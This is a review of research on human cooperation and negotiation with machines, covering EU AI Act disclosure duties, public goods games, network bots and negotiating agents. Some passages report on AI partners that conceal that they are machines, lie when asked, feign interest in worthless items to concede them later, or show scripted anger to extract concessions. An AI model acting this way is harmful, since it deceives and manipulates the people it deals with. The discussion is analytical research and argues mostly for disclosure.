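Some participants knew only that their partner might have delegated the decision to ChatGPT. They thought delegation was likely but behaved much as they would have with a human, so a general warning that AI might be involved did no measurable harm. People were slightly more willing to delegate when the other side would not find out (41% of decisions versus 38%), perhaps because they expected a penalty if it did.

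### What European law requires

In the European Union, a general warning of this kind stopped being enough on 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Providers outside the EU are also covered if people in the EU use the system's output.

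Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but they got no extra time to meet the disclosure duty. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The Act does not use the word "agent", as Conventus Law points out, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that agents that negotiate, make purchases or conclude contracts must disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, the agent should identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

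A single prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough, but the European Commission expects reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice and complaints handling. An agent must also disclose what it is when someone asks. Putting a notice in the terms and conditions, calling the agent an "assistant", or stating that a website's services use AI does not count as disclosure. The exception for obvious cases applies only when there is almost no doubt that the agent is a machine, and helpdesk chatbots do not qualify under the guidelines.

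An AI shopkeeper serving the public in the EU would have to say that it is an AI and name the shop it works for. Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require it to explain how it will respond to a customer who haggles or pays late. The duty does not apply to simple rule-based replies, so it might not cover a program that only followed a fixed table of moves. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which could include experiments like the one with S++. That exemption would not cover a company's agent that also serves customers.

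### Concealing the machine or improving its policy

Where the law leaves a choice about disclosure, designers must decide whether more cooperation would justify deceiving people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that this decision belongs to the people who would be deceived. Because asking them during an interaction would reveal the machine, they would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras auditioning musicians behind a screen, but acknowledge that a screen makes hiring both fairer and better, while hiding a machine may increase efficiency but treat people with less respect and dignity.

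In *Human bias burdens bots*, a report on the experiment (el-Showk, 2019), Talal Rahwan, who led the research, said that a blanket policy "may not always be optimal for all objectives". But Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, hoped for a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

Designers have little practical reason to hide that a partner is a machine if they can improve its policy or messages instead. Hiding that S++ was a machine raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points, and the penalty for ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma was 7 points. Better policies or messages have produced larger gains for openly identified machines. The fair agents gained 13 points over the cooperative ones in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and one conversation with GPT-5.2 raised cooperation by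 35 points. These figures come from different games, and the last two partly reflect differences between cities, so only their rough sizes are comparable.

A responsive policy can also increase cooperation under either label. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people played with programmed partners that the researchers described as either bots or humans. With both labels combined, the odds of cooperation were about 2.5 times as high with tit-for-tat as with a partner that moved at random. Random play is a weak baseline, but the result shows that people respond to a partner's policy as well as to its label.

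If a machine's policy is good enough, hiding that it is a machine may add little. Students cooperated with the fair agents almost as much as with humans, whether or not they knew which they were facing. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, an experiment with 128 people, labelling the bots made no significant difference to the groups' wealth or satisfaction. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, nearly half of players both expected cooperation and cooperated, whether the label was "human" or "AI". Disclosure can even help a machine that claims a large share, as it helped the extortionate program in the long games in China.

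Concealment can also fail. Dvorak and colleagues asked 647 people to pick out ChatGPT's decisions. The participants did no better than chance in most games when they saw only the decisions, but beat chance in four of the five games when they also saw ChatGPT's written reasons. Newer models may be harder to spot, but a customer can ask whether the agent is human, and it must then disclose that it is a machine or give a false answer.

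None of these experiments measured how people behave after they discover such a lie. Suppose that, compared with disclosure from the start, concealment raises cooperation by 10 points until the person finds out and lowers it by 20 points afterwards. Concealment would then increase overall cooperation only if the secret lasted for more than two-thirds of the relationship. Discovery may reduce cooperation even more when the machine relies on promises and warnings, because someone who has caught it lying about what it is has reason to doubt what it says it will do.

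A better approach is to disclose that the partner is a machine and state its policy in the same opening message. The AI shopkeeper could say that it is an AI acting for the shop's owner and that the owner pays for every discount, and then state its rule on late payment. Godazgar and colleagues' results suggest that naming the owner alone would not be enough. The evidence is stronger for stating the rule, provided the machine then follows it.

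## Responding to a defector in a group

When a machine has only one partner, retaliating by defecting hurts only the person who defected. In a group that shares the benefits of cooperation, a machine that stops contributing also lowers the earnings of the people who cooperated. They may not realise that it is retaliating, because it looks like a second defector.

Researchers study this problem with the public goods game. In each round, every player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players. Suppose three people and a machine each receive 20 units, and the multiplier is 1.6. Each unit a player contributes becomes 1.6 units, or 0.4 for each player, so the group gains 0.6 units but the contributor loses 0.6.

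The table shows what happens when one person keeps all 20 units and the other two contribute everything. Fines and rewards cost the sender 4 units and change the receiver's earnings by 12.

| | Defector | Machine | Each of the other two | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defects | 32 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| One person defects and the machine contributes | 44 | 24 | 24 | 116 |
| The machine withholds its 20 units too | 36 | 36 | 16 | 104 |
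| The machine contributes and fines the defector | 32 | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| The machine contributes and rewards the other two | 44 | 16 | 36 | 132 |
| The other three play without the defector | 20 | 32 | 32 | 116 |

When the machine withholds its contribution, the defector and the two cooperators each lose 8 units, and the machine earns 12 more. A lone machine playing grim trigger also cannot make cooperating more profitable than defecting in this game, however long the game lasts. A person who defects in every round earns 44 units in the first round and 36 in each later round, even if the machine never contributes again, while a person who always contributes earns 32 a round. Defecting stops being more profitable only if at least two of the other three players respond by withholding for good. With two withholding, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if the continuation probability,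 δ, is at least 0.75. With all three, δ must be at least 0.5.

The last three rows of the table show responses aimed at one person. The fine cancels the 12 units that the defector gained. The rewards also remove the advantage of defecting, because the defector would have earned the same 44 units by contributing and receiving a reward. Playing without the defector leaves that person with only their own 20 units, while the cooperators earn no less than they would under full cooperation. All three responses require the machine to identify the defector.

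### Rewards and fines

*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewards and fines reduce the machine penalty. The researchers recruited 1,988 people in the United States to play 20 rounds in groups of four, with the endowment, multiplier and prices used above. Every player was human. The researchers told some groups this, and told the members of others that their three partners were machines. The results therefore show how people treat partners they believe to be machines, but not what happens when a machine hands out the fines.

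The researchers also varied what people could see and do after each round. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the machine penalty, in units contributed out of 20.

| What people could see and do | Machine penalty |
|---|---|
| See only the total contribution | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and give rewards | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and impose fines | 1.0 to 4.2 |
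| See each contribution and choose a reward or a fine for each partner | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards or fines alone raised contributions with both kinds of partner but left a gap between the two. When people could use both rewards and fines, the researchers found no credible evidence of a gap, although the interval includes a penalty of up to 2.3 units.

Two changes closed the gap. People who believed their partners were machines contributed 1.8 units more when they had both tools than when they had only one (p = 0.025). People who believed their partners were human contributed 1 unit less, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). If both differences are real, about a third of the narrowing came from an undesirable drop in contributions among people who believed their partners were human.

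#### Why having both tools might matter

People used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to impose fines, whether they believed their partners were humans or machines. When rewards were the only tool, people used 73% of their opportunities to reward supposed humans and 47% to reward supposed machines. When fines were available too, these figures fell to 46% and 31%. Since rewards fell for both kinds of partner, their frequency does not explain why the gap closed.

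Makovi and colleagues propose an explanation based on what people did after receiving rewards. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three of them from supposed humans kept their contributions steady. People who received as many from supposed machines contributed less in the next round, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. When fines were also available, this testing stopped. A statistical test supports the difference (p = 0.022), but the researchers ran it after noticing the pattern in the data, and they call the explanation exploratory. They had not expected combining rewards and fines to have a special effect, or designed the experiment to find out why it might.

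A designer who only wants more cooperation may not need both rewards and fines. Average bonuses were $4.21 with rewards alone, $3.83 with both, $3.05 with fines alone and $2.95 when people could see contributions but not respond to them. Rewards did well partly because each one cost 4 units and gave the receiver 12, adding 8 units to the group's earnings, while each fine destroyed 16. A shop's discounts for reliable customers would not create money in this way.

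#### When fines cost more than they gain

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on fines, with 7,100 people and no machines. It varied 14 features of the game, including group size, the number of rounds and the price of a fine, across 360 conditions. In the first wave of experiments, fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But they reduced earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything.

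The effect of fines varied widely around these averages. In a second wave, with 8 to 12 repetitions of each condition, fines cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. Whether players could talk to one another was the best predictor of the effect. A designer therefore cannot assume that fines that helped in one experiment will help a different group, and should measure earnings as well as contributions.

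#### Who enforces cooperation with a machine

People are less likely to punish a group member for exploiting a machine than for exploiting a human, as Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) found in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. In their experiment, one player could share money equally with a second player or keep it all. A third player watched and could then give up a quarter of their own money to destroy half of the first player's. These observers punished 48% of people who refused to share with a human, but only 27% of people who refused to share with a bot.

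Observers also had less to gain by defending a bot. In a later stage, another participant decided how much money to entrust to the observer. Observers who had fined someone for not sharing with a human were entrusted with 21 percentage points more than observers who had chosen not to. When the victim was a bot, the difference was only 5 percentage points.

A machine that imposes fines itself may fare better. Bots that fined selfish people gained 19 points of trust, about as much as humans who did the same. Observers fined 42% of selfish bots, so they showed them no clear leniency. These are also effects of the label, because the comparison is between the same actions by humans and by bots.

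### One bot among three people

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* varied a machine's behaviour and its label. The 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. The bot contributed everything, matched the group's average contribution from the previous round, or contributed nothing. The researchers described the bot to some groups as human and to others as an AI. After each round people saw only the group's total, so they could not tell who contributed what.

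The bot's policy made little difference to what people contributed. Under all three policies and both labels, average contributions began at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40. People contributed an estimated 2.8 tokens less with the conditional bot than with the unconditional one (95% confidence interval from 8.2 less to 2.6 more), and 1.1 tokens more with the bot that gave nothing (from 4.5 less to 6.7 more). These estimates adjust for what the other players gave in the previous round, which could hide some of the bot's influence, but the unadjusted averages also largely overlapped.

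The unconditional bot contributed 100 tokens a round, which gave every player, including the bot, 37.5 tokens. The bot therefore lost 62.5 tokens a round, and people did not contribute detectably more in return. A designer might accept that loss to make the group richer, but not to teach the group to cooperate.

The label also made little difference. Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower in groups whose fourth member was labelled "AI" than in groups whose fourth member was labelled "human", with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 tokens lower to 2.95 higher. The analysis treats the three people in each group as independent, although they all reacted to the same totals, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

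Afterwards, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with someone they believed to be another member of their group. About half of those whose group had included a bot labelled "human" cooperated, whichever policy the bot had followed. About two-thirds of those who had played with a conditionally cooperative bot labelled "AI" cooperated. With roughly 40 people for each combination of policy and label, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers found no systematic effect of policy or label.

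#### Why the label mattered in one experiment and not in the other

When people saw only totals, Makovi and colleagues found a penalty equal to 12% to 20% of what players had to contribute. *Bounded Normative Equivalence* found a difference of less than 5%. The paper suggests that anonymous totals make the machine's identity less clear, and that a majority of human members may also protect against the penalty.

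The second suggestion fits the evidence better. Makovi and colleagues' participants also saw only totals in the first condition, and they still contributed less when they believed all three partners were machines. When the researchers said that only one or two partners were machines, contributions were no different from those in groups believed to be all human. A contribution to a mixed group still benefits other people, which may matter for the same reason that people share more with a machine when a human receives its earnings.

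The bot's policy had so little effect because people saw only anonymous totals. A bot that matched the group's average was retaliating against low contributions, but nobody could see it doing so. People in a group can learn a machine's policy only if they can see its contributions or are told what it is doing.

### Changing who is connected to whom

A machine can also help cooperators get away from a defector. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested this with 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. Each person started with connections to about four others, their neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, a person either paid 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or gave nothing. People could not withhold money from a defector without also withholding it from all their other neighbours.

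In most groups, the researchers connected each person to one bot. Some of these bots only played the game, either always cooperating or following tit-for-tat. Others always cooperated and also offered their neighbour the chance to make or break a connection with another person.

| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
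| A change of connection chosen at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new connection to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut a connection to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only cooperated or played tit-for-tat did not stop cooperation from declining. Tit-for-tat was too weak here for the same reason as in the four-player game. A person with five or six neighbours, including the bot, saved about 27 cents a round by defecting, and the bot could take back only 10.

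Offering people connections to cooperators failed because the bots also made the offer to defectors, who then had more people to exploit. Offering to cut connections with defectors let cooperators group together, and over time the cooperators began to earn more than the defectors.

These results concern what the bots did, because in most sessions people did not know that any bots were present. In an extra set of sessions, the researchers showed people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from bots, and the offers to cut connections still worked.

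Shirado and Christakis added a single bot that adapted to its neighbours to each of eight further groups, and cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a bot. The bot, which had five connections, dropped neighbours who defected and connected to cooperators. It then offered its cooperative neighbours the chance to drop any defectors they were connected to and, once they had none left, introduced them to more cooperators. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were introductions, which had failed when bots offered them to everyone from the start.

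#### Keeping defectors connected

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) challenges the idea that defectors should be isolated. The study used almost the same game, with 16 people and 15 rounds, but a single program monitored the whole network and recommended changes to its connections, which people could reject. One version of the program followed a rule modelled on the earlier bots, separating defectors from cooperators and connecting cooperators with each other. Another learned its own policy by trial and error with simulated players.

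Cooperation in the groups averaged 69.5% at the start. In the last round it was 42.8% when connections never changed, 57.0% with random recommendations, 61.2% with the rule that separated defectors, and 77.7% with the learned policy. The learned policy moved defectors into small neighbourhoods almost entirely of cooperators. It recommended many connections between cooperators and defectors early on and protected cooperators more as the game continued.

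In Shirado and Christakis' data, people were more likely to cooperate when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated. The learned policy gave defectors both conditions, which may explain why it worked. Cooperating also costs less with fewer neighbours, at 5 cents each. The policy did not make defection unprofitable, since the defectors in these groups still earned more on average than the cooperators.

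Separating defectors worked much better in the first study than in the second. The first study's bots were cooperative neighbours and used local information, and its games were twice as long. These differences could explain some of the gap, but so could chance, with 8 groups in one condition and 11 in the other. In both studies, it was a mistake to introduce defectors to cooperators without protecting the cooperators.

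A designer can apply this approach without a neural network. McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that imitated the learned policy using only the players' last choices and the round number, and it did as well as the network. The probability that the rule recommended breaking a connection between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last.

#### Shutting a defector out for a few rounds

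A machine that controls a shared resource can exclude someone temporarily. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a program divided a pool of up to 200 units among four people. Each person kept some of their share and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before going back into the pool. If the pool ran out, the game ended.

Equal shares let people keep everything without being excluded, and only 5% of those games reached round 40 with all four players still receiving money. When shares were proportional to what each person had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round. They then had nothing to return, so they were excluded permanently, as under grim trigger. Of these games, 60% reached the last round, but none still had all four players.

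A program trained to maximise the players' total earnings learned to exclude defectors for about one to five rounds and then make them a generous offer. It kept 65% of games going to the end, more than half of them with all four players. People also earned more in total than under either fixed rule.

The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that they could explain to players. It divided the pool almost in proportion to past returns when the pool was low, and equally when it was full. Players earned about as much under this rule as under the trained program in the first comparison, and slightly less than under a retrained version in a later one. They still found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play with it again.

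### Choosing between human and AI partners

People can also respond to a disappointing partner by choosing a different one next time. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in three experiments with 975 people, reported in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. In each round, a person with 10 points could keep them or give them to one of two candidates, who then received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the person could ask both candidates a question. In mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots built on the language model GPT-4o. The pairings changed each round and nobody could recognise an earlier partner, so people could learn what humans and bots were like in general but not what a particular candidate was like.

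In the first experiment, bots returned an average of 19.1 points, while human candidates returned 11.4. But when the researchers did not say which candidates were bots, people chose humans 45% of the time and bots 41%. They expected about 13 points from a human and 14 from a bot. They had attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to bots, even though the bots' messages were more than twice as long.

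In the second experiment, the researchers labelled the candidates in some groups. The table shows how often people chose each kind of candidate when they could see the labels.

| | Chose a human | Chose a bot | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 53% | 36% | 11% |
| Last five rounds | 39% | 54% | 7% |

People already expected bots to return at least as much as humans, so low expectations do not explain their initial bias against bots. The bias resembles the one in the three-person bargains described earlier, in which people more often left out players labelled AI. Here, however, people saw after every round what each kind of candidate had returned, and the label helped them match those returns to the right kind of partner.

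The bots followed the same instructions whether they were hidden or visible, so the label caused the difference between the two cases. The reversal also depended on the bots' behaviour. If they had returned less than people did, the same labels would have helped people avoid them.

When the games lasted 18 rounds, people eventually chose bots more often than humans, even when the candidates weren't labeled. But people also increasingly kept their points, and those who misjudged the candidates most were the most likely to keep them. Hiding which candidates were machines therefore led people to turn down some trustworthy candidates as well as untrustworthy ones.

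## Answering offers in a negotiation

A person who dislikes how a machine negotiates can usually refuse the deal, and then neither side gains. The machine therefore needs a policy for conceding neither too much nor too little. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the person can cooperate or defect. Cooperating means conceding, being truthful about their priorities or keeping a deal, and defecting means doing the opposite.

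| What the person does | Mild answer | Harsh answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes | Concede about as much | Keep the gain and ask for more |
| Refuses to concede | Hold firm until they move | Walk away |
| Misrepresents their priorities | Judge offers only by what they are worth to the machine | Walk away |
| Breaks a deal | Ask them to do their part first next time | Refuse further deals |

The machine can also show anger at any of these moves, but the anger is only words unless its later offers change too. Walking away makes sense when the best offer is worth less than the machine's alternative, such as selling to someone else. When the offer is worth more, walking away is a punishment that costs the machine money and can pay off only if it leads to better offers in later negotiations.

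### An example with three issues

The payoffs in this example come partly from an experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*. People sold a batch of mobile phones to a machine and bargained over price, warranty length and service contract length. Each issue had nine levels, so there were eight steps between the buyer's best outcome and the seller's best. The sellers did not know the machine's payoffs. Suppose the machine cares most about the warranty, while the person cares most about the price.

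| Issue | Value to the person of each step in their favour | Cost to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 15 |
| Service contract | 30 | 30 |
| Warranty | 15 | 50 |

Either side would earn 760 points by winning every step on every issue. Suppose that having no deal is worth 190 points to each.

A soft machine might open by asking for everything and then concede one step on every issue in each round. The person gains 95 points a round by refusing and waiting. After six rounds the machine is down to 190 points, its limit, and the person has 570. A person who also knew the machine's priorities could take every step on price and service, leave the machine half of the warranty steps, and finish with 700 points to the machine's 200.

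Now suppose the machine concedes a step on an issue only when the person does. If the person never concedes, there is no deal and both get 190 points. If the person concedes step by step, they meet in the middle on every issue and get 380 each, so refusing leaves the person 190 points worse off.

The machine can improve on this by trading across issues. When the person concedes a step on the warranty, they lose 15 points and the machine gains 50. The machine responds by conceding a step on price, so it loses 15 points and the person gains 50. After eight such exchanges, the person has the best price and the machine has the best warranty. If they then split the service contract evenly, each gets 520 points.

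| Machine's policy | What the person does | Person's points | Machine's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes every round | Refuses until the machine reaches its limit | 570 | 190 |
| Matches concessions issue by issue | Refuses throughout | 190 | 190 |
| Matches concessions issue by issue | Concedes step by step | 380 | 380 |
| Matches concessions and trades across issues | Trades | 520 | 520 |

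If each side waits for the other to concede first, neither will. The machine can avoid this by opening with one concession on price, just as tit-for-tat opens by cooperating. The concession costs the machine little and is worth a lot to the person.

A deadline weakens the policy. Suppose that just before time runs out, the person has offered a deal worth 285 points to the machine. The machine would lose 95 points by refusing, so a person who expects it to give in has reason to wait. In a one-off sale, the machine should accept. With a regular supplier, refusing might raise the offer to 380 in every later negotiation, a gain of 95 each time. Refusing is then worthwhile if the expected number of later negotiations is at least one, which requires a continuation probability, δ, of at least 0.5.

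A person can also exploit matching by lying. Suppose they claim that the warranty matters to them as much as the price, then offer to give it up in return for the best price and the best service contract. The machine treats this as fair because it keeps 400 points on the warranty and gives up 360 on the other two issues. The person gives up only 120 points and finishes with 640.

If both sides lied and split every issue evenly, each would get 380. That is less than the 400 an honest machine gets when the person lies, so these payoffs make lying a game of Chicken, in which greed is the only reason to defect. With other payoffs, lying could be a prisoner's dilemma.

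### When people refuse a stubborn agent

Early negotiating agents trained by trial and error often held firm for too long. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), people and agents discussed in ordinary English how to divide books, hats and balls, which each side valued differently. Agents trained to maximise their own points negotiated with people for an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for agents that only imitated human negotiators. The point-maximising agents often reworded the same demand. This worked on the simulated partner used in training, but many people preferred to take nothing rather than give in. Some agents also learned to ask for an item worth nothing to them so that they could concede it later.

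*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) traces the stubbornness to the simulated partner. The partner had learned from human conversations, about 80% of which ended in a deal, so it accepted even very bad offers. An agent trained with this partner had little chance to learn that a partner might leave.

Chawla and colleagues trained six agents on the same task and had each negotiate with about 100 people. Three agents were selfish, meaning that training rewarded them only for their own points. The other three were fair, meaning that the researchers subtracted three-quarters of the difference between the two sides' scores from their reward. The agents also differed in the partner they trained with.

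In *Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), Sunder, Vig and colleagues tested negotiating agents on 38 of their coworkers. The two sides exchanged offers about which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth positive or negative points to each side. The selfish agents learned to maximise their own points, while the prosocial agents got credit only for deals that left both sides with a positive score and could not be improved for one side without hurting the other.

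The table gives scores as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Agent | Negotiations without a deal | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract clauses, 2018** | | | |
| Prosocial, trained with a prosocial partner | 13% | 58% | 62% |
| Prosocial, trained with a selfish partner | 7% | 57% | 57% |
| Selfish, trained with a prosocial partner | 28% | 61% | 39% |
| Selfish, trained with a selfish partner | 26% | 58% | 44% |
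| **Books, hats and balls, 2023** | | | |
| Fair (three versions) | 5–6% | 58–60% | 56–59% |
| Selfish, trained with an imitation of people | 20% | 56% | 47% |
| Selfish, trained with a fair partner | 24% | 52% | 46% |
| Selfish, trained with a selfish partner | 10% | 59% | 62% |

Agents trained to be selfish gained little or nothing extra, but in most cases the people facing them did much worse. In the 2023 experiment, selfish agents earned more than fair ones when negotiations ended in a deal, but failed negotiations cancelled this advantage. The refusal rates from 2018 may be too high because the researchers rewarded people for each game in which they outscored the agent, so someone about to finish behind had little reason to accept an offer.

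One selfish agent got good results for both sides. It had trained with a partner that would not give in, and any conversation that reached 20 messages ended with no points for either side. In one negotiation over a book, a ball and three hats, the person valued only the book, at 10 points, while the agent valued the ball at 5, the book at 2 and each hat at 1. After the person insisted on the book, the agent proposed taking the ball and two hats. The person got all 10 points and the agent got 7. The agent could have got 8 by also taking the third hat, which was worth nothing to the person.

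Training with a selfish partner did not have this effect in 2018. When Sunder and colleagues trained two selfish agents together, one learned to yield and the other finished ahead. They kept the one that finished ahead for their tests between agents. If they did the same for their tests with people, they left out the agent that had learned to compromise.

They also built an agent that switched between the other four. It learned to begin with selfish offers and become more generous over time. People and this agent failed to agree in 12% of negotiations and scored almost the same, 56% for the people and 57% for the agent. Selfish opening offers therefore did not deter many people, as long as concessions followed.

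### Whether tough agents make people less honest

A machine's toughness may also affect how honestly people negotiate afterwards. *Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) reports an experiment on this, and *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Mell, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) analyzes it more fully. The later paper covers 190 of the 235 Americans recruited, although the earlier one gives 225 of 290.

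Participants first said how they would like an AI agent to negotiate on their behalf, rating each tactic from 1 (they would never authorise it) to 7 (they certainly would). They then had ten minutes to divide 20 items with what they believed was another participant's agent. Afterwards, they could change their ratings.

The tough agents opened by demanding nearly everything. They made a moderate concession after the first refusal and much smaller ones after that, until they reached a fair division. The fair agents built up a deal gradually, offering each side one of the items it valued most. Half the agents in each group were polite and half were rude. If time was running out, every agent made a final offer that slightly favoured the person. All of them answered questions about their priorities, and none lied.

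Tough agents earned 36.6 points on average and fair agents 32.0. People earned 24.7 points with tough agents and 30.0 with fair ones. Toughness moved points from the person to the agent and left the total almost unchanged. The agents' politeness did not significantly affect either side's points.

| Willingness to authorise | Before a tough agent | After | Before a fair agent | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
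| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Displays of negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |
| All deceptive or manipulative tactics | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

People's willingness to use deceptive or manipulative tactics fell after they negotiated with a fair agent (p = 0.03) and rose after they negotiated with a tough one, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The difference between these changes was significant (p = 0.02). The experiment is therefore better evidence that fair bargaining reduces people's willingness to deceive than that tough bargaining increases it.

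People who went on to face fair agents gave higher ratings beforehand than those who went on to face tough ones, so both groups' ratings may partly have moved back towards the average. The final sample contained 110 people who had faced tough agents and only 80 who had faced fair ones. If the researchers assigned people evenly, most of the 45 they excluded had faced fair agents. They excluded people who failed attention checks or ran out of time, so those who remained may have been unusually quick to agree with a fair agent. Because of these exclusions, the experiment also gives no useful refusal rate.

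Where people did become more willing to deceive, Mell and colleagues suggest that facing a tough opponent led them to play tough in return. But the ratings concerned what people's own agents would do in later negotiations, so any retaliation would fall on someone else. Simple copying does not explain the change, because the tough agents never deceived people. Nor does simple revenge for a poor score, since the difference remained after Mell and colleagues accounted for the points people had earned.

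People may also be readier to deceive through an agent than in person. In another study by Mell and colleagues, inexperienced negotiators were more willing to endorse deception when they imagined programming an agent than when they imagined negotiating themselves. Experienced negotiators endorsed it about equally in both cases. A follow-up study found a similar pattern, but the overall difference between the two situations was not significant. A designer should therefore expect some people to instruct their agents to mislead, and should have the machine check important claims whoever makes them.

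### Anger, happiness and warmth

In the dilemma, a smile or a look of regret can show which outcome a partner wants. In a negotiation, anger can suggest what the other side will accept. A seller may conclude that an angry buyer will accept only a very good offer, and lower the price to avoid losing the deal. The seller has less reason to lower the price when the buyer is happy.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested this with 150 students in the phone negotiation described above. The students knew their partner was a computer and that they would earn nothing if they failed to agree. The computer made the same six offers to everyone, rising in value to the seller from 110 to 285 points. After the seller's first, third and fifth offers, the computer showed anger, happiness or no emotion, using an animated face in some groups and typed messages in others, such as "This is a ridiculous offer,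 it really pisses me off".

Between their first and last offers, sellers gave up an average of 151 points to the angry computer, 100 to the neutral one and 48 to the happy one. The difference between the angry and happy computers was significant, but neither differed significantly from the neutral one (p = 0.16 in both cases). Faces and text had similar effects.

De Melo and colleagues excluded 24 students who reached a deal before the sixth round because they thought these students were probably not taking the task seriously. Earlier studies with human partners did the same, but this also removes anyone who accepted early because the anger frightened them. The computer also kept showing the same emotion, anger or happiness, whatever the seller offered. A machine that showed anger at a generous offer would probably confuse people, or teach them that its anger meant nothing.

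Anger can backfire when people attach moral importance to what they are negotiating about. In *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014) found that in such cases people conceded less to an angry face and more to a sad one. People who can easily go elsewhere also have little reason to put up with an angry machine. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) cite an experiment in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

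Vaccaro and Curhan propose testing AI negotiators on two separate scales, warmth and dominance. Warmth is how much a negotiator attends to the other side and the relationship, and dominance is how strongly it pursues its own interests. A designer can ask a language model to be high in both, though people often treat them as opposites. Researchers could vary each trait in small steps and measure the machine's share, the total gain and how the other side feels about the deal.

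Their paper is a research plan and has no results of its own. The earlier findings it cites, mostly from people negotiating with people, are mixed. In one experiment, a warm style led to worse financial results when the two sides were dividing a fixed amount. In another, displays of positive emotion made deals more likely and won concessions. Agreeable and outgoing people do worse when haggling over a single price, but not when the two sides can find trades that benefit both.

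The experiment by Mell and colleagues roughly suggests how the two scales might work with machines. Toughness resembles dominance and politeness resembles warmth, and only toughness affected the points scored. A warm tone may therefore do little to reduce a machine's points in a single negotiation if its offers stay the same, though politeness may matter more when customers decide whether to come back.

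### People against language models

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people negotiate with current language models in a board game. Four players competed for territory, and each had a secret goal. They could talk in private and agree to share information, send each other troops or not attack each other, but nothing forced them to keep their word. Forty students and academics played a total of 82 games, each against three language-model agents.

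The researchers also ran games from the same starting positions with language models in all four seats. The table compares people with the average for the six models they used and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| | People | Average language model | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
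| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the first figure for people at 73.5%, but either value is below the models' rate. People bargained harder than the average model and gave away much less. They broke significantly more agreements than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but the difference from the average model could be due to chance (p = 0.43). The difference in how often they made counteroffers could also be due to chance (p = 0.057).

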